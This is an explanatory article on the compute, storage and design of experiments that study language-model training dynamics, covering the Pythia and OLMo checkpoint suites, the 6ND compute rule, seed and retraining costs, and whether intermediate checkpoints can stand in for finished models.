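# Compute for studying training dynamics: checkpoint suites, random seeds and retraining

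## What does an experiment on training dynamics consist of, and what drives its cost?

Training dynamics are the changes a neural network goes through between its random starting state and its finished one. A network consists largely of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes little by little in response to data. Much of the research concerns language models, which learn to predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To learn how an ability, a bias or an internal structure developed, researchers usually need more than the finished weights: copies of the model saved during training, models trained the same way from different random weights, or models trained on different data. All of these take computing time, and the amount can differ by a factor of several thousand depending on the design of the experiment.

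### The parts of a training run

At each step of a training run, the model receives a batch of text, the computer calculates the loss, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, and a better model has a lower loss.

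Pythia illustrates the scale of these experiments. It is a set of 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators built for this kind of research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Each model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in total. The team saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights at one step) per model: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

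The seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the exact sequence of data batches. EleutherAI released the tools to reconstruct this sequence for its Pythia models, so a researcher can look up which text a model was trained on between any two checkpoints.

Resuming a training run requires more than the model's weights. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (how steeply the loss changes with that weight) and one of the gradient's square. These averages are called the optimizer state. A researcher who only wants to examine a checkpoint can ignore them, but *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that resuming without them can cause large spikes or noisy updates. *FastPersist* (2024) lists two other parts of a complete checkpoint, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule,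 which is the planned rise and fall of the optimizer's step size.

### Why safety researchers look at training

Most interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a finished model. Developmental interpretability studies when internal structures form during training, what they replace and whether they last. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares the difference to that between anatomy and embryology, and suggests the developmental approach could help safety by detecting precursors of dangerous behaviour during training.

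Studying only the finished model can also mislead researchers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of neurons that respond only to one class of output. Other researchers found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, although they had seemed a promising way to understand what a network computes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes perhaps the clearest practical result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered proxies for biohazardous knowledge out of the training text. The resulting models did not acquire the knowledge, and hostile fine-tuning (further training meant to bring it out) did not easily instil it. The evidence for early warning is weaker. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the demonstrations that an internal change precedes a change in behaviour are retrospective, meaning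 that researchers identified the mechanism in the finished model and then looked for it in saved checkpoints. Some safety researchers hold that fixes after training cannot wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept this in their position paper and want the study of training to supplement such fixes.

### Checkpoints, seeds and retraining

Researchers can follow one run through many checkpoints to see when changes happen during training. The standard example is the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, at the same time as the models get better at using a long context.

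The spacing of the checkpoints limits what such a study can detect. If the same window held for Pythia, it would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 by our calculation, and only one of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, at step 2,000, would fall inside it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used Pythia because training such models from scratch costs too much, and so had to treat every 1,000 batches as if the model had been trained on them at a single moment.

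Researchers can't tell from one run whether a result is a regularity or an accident, so they repeat the run with a different seed and everything else unchanged. Biderman and colleagues point out in the position paper that averaging over seeds treats whatever varies between them as noise. They cite Rivière and Trott, who found that the attention heads most responsible for telling word senses apart sit in different layers in different seeds. Researchers might therefore be able to claim that a model develops such heads, but not that the heads sit in a particular layer.

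Checkpoints and seeds together can't establish what causes a change, since two things that appear in the same window in every run may both result from something else. Testing for a cause requires changing one part of the setup, such as the architecture or the data, and training again. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that an induction circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than they otherwise would. O'Brien's experiment changed the data instead. Barez and colleagues consider controlled manipulation of the training data the strongest evidence on how data shape capabilities, but add that researchers rarely attempt it at realistic scale because of the expense.

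### The 6ND rule

Researchers count computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate that the field still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025) derives the formula by counting operations per token. In the forward pass, which turns input into predictions, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass computes how the loss depends on each weight and on each layer's inputs, which the layer below needs to continue the calculation. Each of these two computations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which adds 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, compared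 with 2N for running the model.

The 6N rule leaves out the attention computation that compares tokens with one another. *CWM* puts this at 6 × S × d × L FLOP per training token, for sequence length S, model width d and L layers. For Pythia-1B (S = 2,048, d = 2,048, L = 16), this works out to 4 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, or about 7% of 6N, which is small enough to ignore when budgeting.

The choice of which parameters to count in N matters more for small models. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output head, the final layer that turns vectors back into token probabilities. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) excludes the table but counts the head. This matches the actual compute more closely, because looking up a row in a table takes almost no compute, whereas the output head requires a full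 matrix multiplication. In the smallest Pythia model, only 19 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside the table and the head. If those two are equal in size, N works out to about 45 million, so the full count overstates the compute by more than half and Kaplan's convention understates it by more than half. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns of this bias in small models. For models with a billion parameters or more, the total count is good enough.

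For Pythia-1B the rule gives 6 × 1.0 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Biderman and colleagues report that the run took 4,830 GPU-hours on 40 GB Nvidia A100 chips. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so the run would have lasted about three days on 64 processors. Each chip therefore averaged 1.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia specifies a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ for the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run achieved about a third of the peak.

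The chips did more work than that figure counts, because Pythia's configuration turned on "activation checkpointing", which is unrelated to saved checkpoints. To save memory, the chip discards intermediate results and computes them again during the backward pass. This adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises the work done to about 8ND and the chip's utilization to about 44% (calculated here, assuming that every layer recomputes everything). The lower utilization figure is the right one for converting a planned 6ND into A100-hours, because 6ND excludes the recomputation.

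### Adding measurement and storage

The cost of a whole study then has three terms:

total cost = runs × training cost + checkpoints × cost of one measurement + storage

The number of checkpoints is the total over all runs. The first two terms are in FLOP or GPU-hours and the last is in bytes, so adding them requires converting each to money.

Storage depends on whether anyone will resume training from the checkpoints. Weights in 16-bit format take 2 bytes per parameter, so 154 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model take about 0.3 TB. A resumable checkpoint also stores the optimizer's 32-bit master copy of the weights (4 bytes per parameter) and Adam's two running averages (4 bytes each). This brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, the figure in both *TierCheck* (2026) and *FastPersist*. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a format that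 needs only 12 because it omits the 16-bit copy, which the software can rebuild from the master weights on loading. At 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, the same 154 checkpoints take 1.8 to 2.2 TB.

Two terabytes fit on one ordinary disk, but checkpoints of frontier open models need far more storage. The Olmo-core paper gives the example of a model with 166.7 billion parameters and a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB, so 154 such checkpoints would take up about 308 TB.

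### Which term dominates

Some measurements take almost no compute. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) analysed Pythia weights straight from disk and used PyTorch only to open the files. More often, researchers run the model on test text. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, running T tokens through each of K checkpoints takes 2NTK floating-point operations. That is KT/(3D) of the training compute, regardless of model size. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues traced learning curves for one million tokens. With that many tokens, measuring all 154 Pythia checkpoints takes about 1/5,800 of the compute of one training run.

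The table applies this to a model the size of Pythia-1B. All its figures are calculated, assuming one million test tokens per measurement, the same rate of chip use as in training, and storage of only the 16-bit weights.

| Study | New training (A100-hours) | Measurement (A100-hours) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 public checkpoints of one run | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 TB |
| Ten new seeds, 154 checkpoints each | 48,300 | 8 | 3 TB |
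| One retraining on altered data, compared with the original at the last step | 4,830 | 0.01 | 4 GB |

When checkpoints from someone else's training run are available, the only computation left is measurement. Transferring the files can take about as long as measuring them. At one gigabit per second, 0.3 TB takes about 40 minutes. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) studied the effect of training compute without pretraining any models, by using checkpoints from Pythia and from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models.

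In studies that vary the random seed or the training data, training takes far more compute than everything else. Biderman and colleagues left repeated seeds out of Pythia because they estimated that 25 would cost about $10 million. O'Brien's three models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, took about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP in total by the 6ND rule, as much as 38 runs of Pythia-1B. Training also takes most of the compute in projects that fit on a single consumer graphics card. *Excess Separability* (2026), a proposal for detecting test questions that have leaked into training data, has an estimated budget of roughly 100 GPU-hours. Continued training of two small Pythia models takes 60 to 80 of those hours, while extracting activations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes under a minute. The plan saves compute by running every combination of conditions only on the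 smaller of the two trained models.

Measuring checkpoints takes more compute than training the model only when the measurement itself resembles training. A study of 154 Pythia checkpoints would match the compute of the original run if it processed 5.8 billion tokens per checkpoint with forward passes alone, or 1.9 billion with both forward and backward passes. Fitting a new interpretability tool at every checkpoint can push a study towards these numbers. Storage matters most for studies that restart a run from many points, because they need the optimizer state at each one.

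## What do public checkpoint suites provide, and what did they cost to make?

Researchers can avoid the cost of training by using a checkpoint suite, a public release of one or more training runs with many checkpoints and, ideally, the data and code. Research on training dynamics often uses two families of language models, Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) OLMo. Pythia keeps as much as possible constant across model sizes, which makes it well suited to comparing them. The OLMo models follow current practice more closely and perform much better.

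### Pythia's design

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because no existing suite met three conditions they considered necessary for scientific work. Anyone should be able to obtain the models and their training data. Researchers should be able to link each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then. The models should share the same design and cover several orders of magnitude in size. GPT-2 and T5 came with one checkpoint per model. The GPT-Neo models had at least 30 each and differ in architecture, data and data order, though researchers commonly treat them as one consistent family.

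Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English text collection of 334 billion tokens, and once on a 207-billion-token copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every run lasted 300 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through the full Pile but about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy. The second pass through that copy begins around step 98,700 (calculated from the batch size), so researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the data start to repeat. The team found no evidence that the repetition hurt benchmark scores.

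All models trained on the same version of the data received the same batches in the same order, so by step 10,000 the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models had processed the same text. By reconstructing the batches, researchers can count how often a given word had appeared in training by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used these counts to study performance on arithmetic and trivia questions. From about step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose terms had appeared more often in their training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it throughout.

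This control makes the models less typical. Every size trains on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest model gets about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The team also used the same batch size for all of them, about two million tokens, which is four to eight times what was standard for models below a billion parameters. The control isn't perfect either. According to an unsigned web page, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the two largest models use a different initialization from the rest because their configurations omitted a value.

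### What Pythia cost

Biderman and colleagues report the number of A100 chips and the GPU-hours for each size. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | A100s used | A100-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 32 | 510 | 0.7 |
| 160M | 32 | 1,030 | 1.3 |
| 410M | 32 | 2,540 | 3.3 |
| 1.0B | 64 | 4,830 | 3.1 |
| 1.4B | 64 | 7,120 | 4.6 |
| 2.8B | 64 | 14,240 | 9.3 |
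| 6.9B | 128 | 33,500 | 10.9 |
| 12B | 256 | 72,300 | 11.8 |
| One model of each size | | 136,070 | |

The team calculated these figures by multiplying the time per step by the number of steps and chips, so the figures exclude time lost to crashes and restarts. The two largest models account for 78% of the total, and a suite whose largest model had 2.8 billion parameters would have needed 30,270 A100-hours.

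GPU-hours don't follow the 6ND rule exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model has 1.7 times as many parameters as the 6.9-billion-parameter model but took 2.2 times as many GPU-hours. Part of the difference is probably due to the extra communication from splitting the larger model across four GPUs instead of two. Very small models also use the hardware inefficiently. Based on the 45 million parameters that account for most of its computation, the 70-million-parameter model would have needed about 220 A100-hours if it had run at the same rate as Pythia-1B, less than half of the 510 it actually took.

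The whole project used 544,280 A100-hours, four times the total in the table, because the team trained the models on both versions of the data and then retrained them all to make the suite as controlled as possible. In the first attempt, three of the sizes used batches of four million tokens and the others used two million. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in the smaller models but to zero in the two largest. The team also had no checkpoints from initialization or the first few hundred steps. It didn't expect fixing these problems to affect its findings, and confirmed this by repeating the analyses on the new models.

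The real total was probably higher than 544,280, because that figure uses the second round's speed for both rounds. Only the second round used Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention that greatly increased the work done per chip.

The team estimated a cost of $10 million for 25 seeds. If this means 25 copies of one eight-model set, each set costs roughly $400,000, or $2.94 per A100-hour, and the whole project roughly $1.6 million.

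### The OLMo line

Ai2 has released checkpoints with each generation of its models. The first report, *OLMo* (2024), describes one model with 1 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. The release included more than 500 checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, the full training corpus, and tools that reproduce the order of the data.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 also offers a 1-billion-parameter version. The models are pretrained in two stages. The first uses 4 or 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text for the three smaller models. The second, often called midtraining, uses much less text, but of higher quality. Ai2's *OLMo* code repository lists checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, along with the training data files and settings for each run.

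The second stage is itself useful for research because Ai2 ran it several times for each model, starting from the same checkpoint. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models each have three runs of about 50 billion tokens with different data orders. The 13-billion model has three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. Ai2 produced the final 7-billion and 13-billion models by averaging the weights from each model's runs.

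A gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints covers 2.1 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 4.2 billion in the 7-billion model and 8.4 billion in the 13-billion model (calculated from Ai2's step and token counts). If induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, they could form entirely before step 1,000 in the 13-billion model.

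*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds the later stages of a modern model's development. It describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and a pretraining dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens. After pretraining, the models go through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, then a stage that teaches them to handle long documents, and finally post-training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team released all of its intermediate checkpoints and the tokens it trained on. It also released models that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so that researchers can study how the pretraining data affect what reinforcement learning achieves. Earlier studies of that question mostly used models whose developers hadn't disclosed their data.

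The later stages can matter more than their size suggests. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how-to instructions, reports scores for eight pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The score rose from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 10.43 at the end of the first stage. Midtraining then raised it to 22.29 and post-training to 27.36. Each midtraining run used about 1.3% as many tokens as the first stage. A study limited to the first stage would have missed most of the improvement on this benchmark.

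The OLMo models are less useful for studying the very start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed how models learn word forms such as plurals and tenses. In Pythia, this learning began before 100 million tokens, which is within the first 48 steps. Pythia has seven checkpoints from that period, including the one before training, and they exist only because the Pythia team trained the suite again. The researchers could not locate when this learning began in Olmo 3, which has no public checkpoints from so early.

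Ai2 has since released two more sets of checkpoints. Olmo Hybrid, announced in March 2026 in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, is a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers, which process text by updating a running state. Its model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, explains how to load the many intermediate checkpoints. The newest release, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026 and consists of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, it is meant for researchers with modest computing resources who want to study how language models learn.

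### What the OLMo models cost

Ettinger and colleagues give unusually detailed costs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The work took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. That is 1.38 million H100-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per hour. The first stage took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on all 1,024, or about 977,000 H100-hours.

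These figures include crashes and other interruptions, unlike Pythia's. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens would take 779,000 H100-hours, but the actual run used about 25% more. Anyone budgeting a large run from its speed alone should probably add a similar margin.

The 56 days exclude the team's earlier work developing its training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They also exclude a later extension of the reinforcement learning, which ran for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 H100-hours.

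The other models' costs can be estimated from published training speeds. The speeds for OLMo 2 come from *OLMo-core*, Ai2's current training code, and those for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model come from Ettinger and colleagues. Except in the last row, the table therefore shows what repeating the first stage would take without interruptions, and the original runs may have cost more.

| Model | First-stage tokens | H100-hours | Basis |
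|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.0 trillion | 20,000 | speed |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 108,000 | speed |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.0 trillion | 302,000 | speed |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 214,000 | speed |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 977,000 | elapsed time |

An H100 is considerably faster than an A100, so these hours aren't comparable with Pythia's. By the 6ND rule, the first training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 24 times as much as one complete set of eight Pythia models. Skila AI's news article *AI2's OLMo Hybrid Trained in 6 Days on 512 GPUs* (2026) gives a pretraining time of 6.19 days for Olmo Hybrid.

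### Other releases with checkpoints

The table compares the main releases. The details on GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM come from Biderman and colleagues' 2023 survey of earlier suites.

| Release | Sizes | Checkpoints | Data and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes, two data versions | 154 per model | Public; same order for all sizes; each batch can be rebuilt |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | Over 500, every 1,000 steps | Public; tools reproduce the order |
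| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | At least every 1,000 steps | Public, with run settings |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | From every stage, but none from the earliest steps | Public, including the exact mix of tokens |
| GPT-Neo | 125M to 20B | At least 30 per model | Datasets and order differ between models |
| OPT | 125M to 175B | Fewer than 10, for three sizes only | Data not public |
| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | At least 8 per model | Researchers must apply for the data; order mostly known |
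| SmolLM3 | 3B | From three training stages | Mainly FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-2 and DCLM, which are public |

BLOOM's data order is mostly known, but when training became unstable, its developers went back and skipped the text that had caused the problem, and they did not document each case. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin (8 and 32 billion parameters), Apertus (8 and 70 billion) and LLM360's K2-V2 (70 billion) as fully open.

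BLOOM and SmolLM3 are particularly useful for multilingual research. BLOOM covers 46 natural languages, and SmolLM3 mainly covers six. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used 59 intermediate checkpoints from the two models to examine how models come to represent different languages in similar ways.

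Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found BLOOM's checkpoints too far apart for their study, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, so they trained an additional model of about 257 million parameters on 16 languages. They saved checkpoints at every power-of-two step and every 5,000 steps. They could still use BLOOM to check whether their findings held in a model with 7.1 billion parameters, which would have been far more expensive to train.

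Licences are rarely an obstacle to using the two main families, Pythia and Olmo. Pythia is under Apache 2.0, which lets people modify and redistribute the models. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports the same licence for all Olmo releases.

Anyone planning to resume training from a public checkpoint should inspect it for optimizer states before budgeting for the experiment. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* notes that Pythia's repositories in the original training format now contain many of these states, although older documentation suggests otherwise. The sampled files also hold the learning-rate schedule position and the random-number generator state. The more convenient versions for the Transformers library provide the weights. Ai2 also offers OLMo 2 in two formats, but the repository's front page doesn't mention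 optimizer states.

### What reuse saves

Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 A100-hours to train, which would cost about $98,000 at the price derived above. Its 154 checkpoints take up 2.1 TB in 16-bit format, and downloading them at one gigabit per second takes just under five hours. Running one million test tokens through every checkpoint takes 5.7 A100-hours, or about $17, if the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. Loading the files and running small batches will add to this, but even ten times the cost would be negligible compared with training.

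Many researchers use only some of the checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues evaluated 27 checkpoints per Pythia model. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, spaced logarithmically from one billion to about four trillion training tokens. The researchers chose OLMo 2 as the best model below 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, and repeated the work on two Pythia models to see whether the result was specific to OLMo.

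With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first stage of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model has about 930 checkpoints. Together they would occupy 13 TB and take more than a day to download at the same speed. Selecting ten of them reduces the download to 140 GB.

Public checkpoints save less compute when a measurement has to cover the whole training set. To study memorization, Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. One such test of the 6.9-billion-parameter model involves about 9.4 billion tokens, as the table shows.

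| Work on Pythia-6.9B | A100-hours (calculated, except training) |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 33,500 |
| One million test tokens at 27 checkpoints | 1.0 |
| One million test tokens at 154 checkpoints | 5.7 |
| Memorization test at one checkpoint | 350 |
| Memorization test at 154 checkpoints | 54,000 |

The last two figures are probably underestimates, because a model generates text one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. Reusing checkpoints still saves the compute needed for the original run, but testing every checkpoint in this way would take more compute than training the model did. Biderman and colleagues decided against trying all reasonable combinations of prompt and answer length because it would have taken about as much compute as retraining all their models.

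### What no public suite offers

The largest gap is at the frontier, where the developers of the most capable closed models don't publish training checkpoints, so outside researchers can't see when those models acquired an ability or a tendency. Open weights alone don't solve this. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but Holmström and colleagues note that Alibaba hasn't disclosed the exact proportions of its training data. Ettinger and colleagues add that the 32-billion-parameter version has no public base model (the model before post-training). Developers can study their own checkpoints. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues reviewed research on how models change with training and scale, and found that most of it used models or checkpoints that weren't public, which makes the results hard for others to check.

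None of the suites in the table combines Pythia's controlled range of sizes with a modern training process. Pythia has eight closely matched sizes but only one stage of pretraining. Olmo 3 has all the later stages, but its two models differ in more than size. The 32-billion-parameter model used batches of eight million tokens instead of four million, had twice the peak learning rate, and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion. If an ability appears earlier in one of them, researchers can't attribute that to size alone. Olmicro's five sizes may help with this, though only below 3 billion parameters.

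Most suites contain only one pretraining run for each model and dataset. The exceptions are PolyPythias, which retrains the smaller Pythia models with different seeds, and DataDecide, which varies the training data.

Public checkpoint suites omit the model's weights from most training steps. Saving Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model at every step would have taken about 2,000 TB of storage for the weights alone. To study a change between two checkpoints more closely, researchers have to resume training from the earlier one, ideally with its optimizer state, and save the model more often.

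## Can an intermediate checkpoint stand in for a model trained to that point?

A checkpoint saved 40 billion tokens into a longer run has the same architecture as a model trained on only 40 billion tokens and has processed the same amount of text, so using it could save a separate training run. But the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, is still high at the checkpoint, while it has fallen close to its minimum by the end of the shorter run.

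### The schedule problem

Large steps move the weights quickly, but each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction, so the weights don't settle while the steps are large. As the steps shrink, the weights settle and the loss falls.

How quickly the learning rate falls depends on the planned length of the run. Suppose the learning rate follows a cosine curve from its peak down to zero. After 40 billion tokens, it would still be at 85% of the peak in a run planned for 160 billion tokens (calculated, ignoring the short rise at the start), but at zero in a run planned for 40 billion.

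In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained more than 100 models to study how the stages of training affect one another, and used only models that had completed their schedules. To test that decision, they trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run. All four received the same brief fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and were then tested on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores are percentages.

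| Model | Six general benchmarks | MATH Level 1, one answer | MATH Level 1, 16 answers | MATH Level 2, one answer | MATH Level 2, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, separate run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B tokens, separate run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

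In the 16-answer columns, a problem counts as solved if any of the 16 answers is correct.

The checkpoints did worse on every measure, but the gap on the general benchmarks was only about a third of a point. Both kinds of model improved by about three points between 20 and 40 billion tokens, so the checkpoints correctly showed progress on these benchmarks. The gap was much larger after fine-tuning. With 16 attempts at Level 1, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many problems as the separately trained model.

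The checkpoints also show a misleading trend on MATH. Their 16-answer scores fall by 2.1 points at Level 1 and 3.9 at Level 2 as pretraining continues from 20 to 40 billion tokens, while the separately trained models' scores barely change. A researcher with only the checkpoints might conclude that extra pretraining had made the model harder to fine-tune. Springer and colleagues argued this about long pretraining in 2025, and Qi and colleagues list that study among those that incomplete decay may have confounded. The claim may still be partly right, since in EvoLM's own finished 1-billion-parameter models, gains after fine-tuning level off beyond 80 billion tokens and some scores on unfamiliar tasks decline after 160 billion.

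The single-answer scores are weak evidence because MATH has only 437 Level 1 test problems, so the 40-billion-token scores of 2.97% and 1.37% correspond to 13 and 6 correct answers. The 16-answer scores are based on many more solved problems, but the comparison appears to include only one pretraining run of each kind. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to both learning-rate decay and data repetition, but don't separate their effects. They warn against using intermediate checkpoints as proxies for fully trained smaller models, and recommend comparing runs that have each completed their own schedule.

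Following this advice takes less than twice the compute of the longest run if the training lengths double each time. For example, separate runs of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens add up to 620 billion. But a separate run for each of Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints would take 72 times the compute of the original run.

### Which claims this affects

The schedule problem affects claims about finished models, such as how much text a model needs to reach a certain score or whether more pretraining helps fine-tuning. It also affects comparisons between suites at equal token counts. At 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model has finished training, while the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is 7.5% of the way through its first stage.

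Claims about the course of a particular run don't have this problem, because the checkpoint itself is what the researcher wants to study. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with simple word statistics. The predictions first matched how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, and later how often it follows longer sequences. This order was the same in three architectures. It was also the same in runs of 2 billion to 300 billion tokens, so it is unlikely to be a product of one particular schedule.

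It can be hard to tell whether a change late in training, such as an improved ability, comes from the additional text the model has seen or from its lower learning rate. Comparing two models at the same point in the same learning-rate schedule removes much of this uncertainty, though the size of an effect may still depend on the point chosen.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, for example, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more efficiently from text if they first train briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. They compared models with and without this initial training on ten benchmarks and averaged the results over four mixtures of training data.

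| Model size | Gain before the decay (points) | Gain in the finished model (points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 500M | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 1B | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| 3B | 1.21 | 1.53 |

The preparation helped at every size, both before and after the learning rate fell. The gains were larger in the finished models, although some of that difference may be noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues also extended some runs to 100 billion tokens. They caution that results from those runs at 21 billion tokens aren't comparable with results from the models that finished at 21 billion, because the schedules differ.

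### Finishing a checkpoint with a short decay run

Researchers can avoid most of the compute needed for separate runs by using a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only at the end. Because the constant phase doesn't depend on the run's planned length, researchers can resume from any checkpoint within it and lower the learning rate over a short additional run. This produces a finished model for that point in training, while the main run continues unchanged.

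Yamaguchi and colleagues used this schedule with the decay in the final 10% of steps. Training their 3-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, took about 1,136 A100-hours. To obtain a finished model at step 4,000, a researcher could resume from step 3,600 and lower the learning rate over the next 400 steps. The table shows the calculated compute needed to produce finished models at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000.

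| Approach | Steps trained | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with only the last model finished | 10,000 | 1,136 |
| One run plus four decay runs | 12,000 | 1,363 |
| Five separate runs | 30,000 | 3,408 |

Four decay runs add 20% to the compute of the main run. The added compute rises quickly with the number of checkpoints, and a decay run for every evenly spaced Pythia checkpoint would take about seven times the compute of the original training. These runs would also require the optimizer state at each starting point.

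The method suits Pythia less well because Pythia's learning rate falls gradually throughout the run. A decay run would start from an already reduced rate, so the resulting model wouldn't exactly match one trained separately for that length. Neither EvoLM nor the bracket study tested whether a decay run closes the gap in the MATH scores. A decay run seems reasonable for claims about finished models, but anyone studying the original run should also keep the undecayed checkpoints, since decay may change the structures being studied.

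### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A score can jump between neighbouring checkpoints without any lasting change in the model. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw this with BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. In one 500-million-parameter model, the preparatory training appeared to raise the score by 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average effect over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 was −0.28 points, and only two of the six showed a gain.

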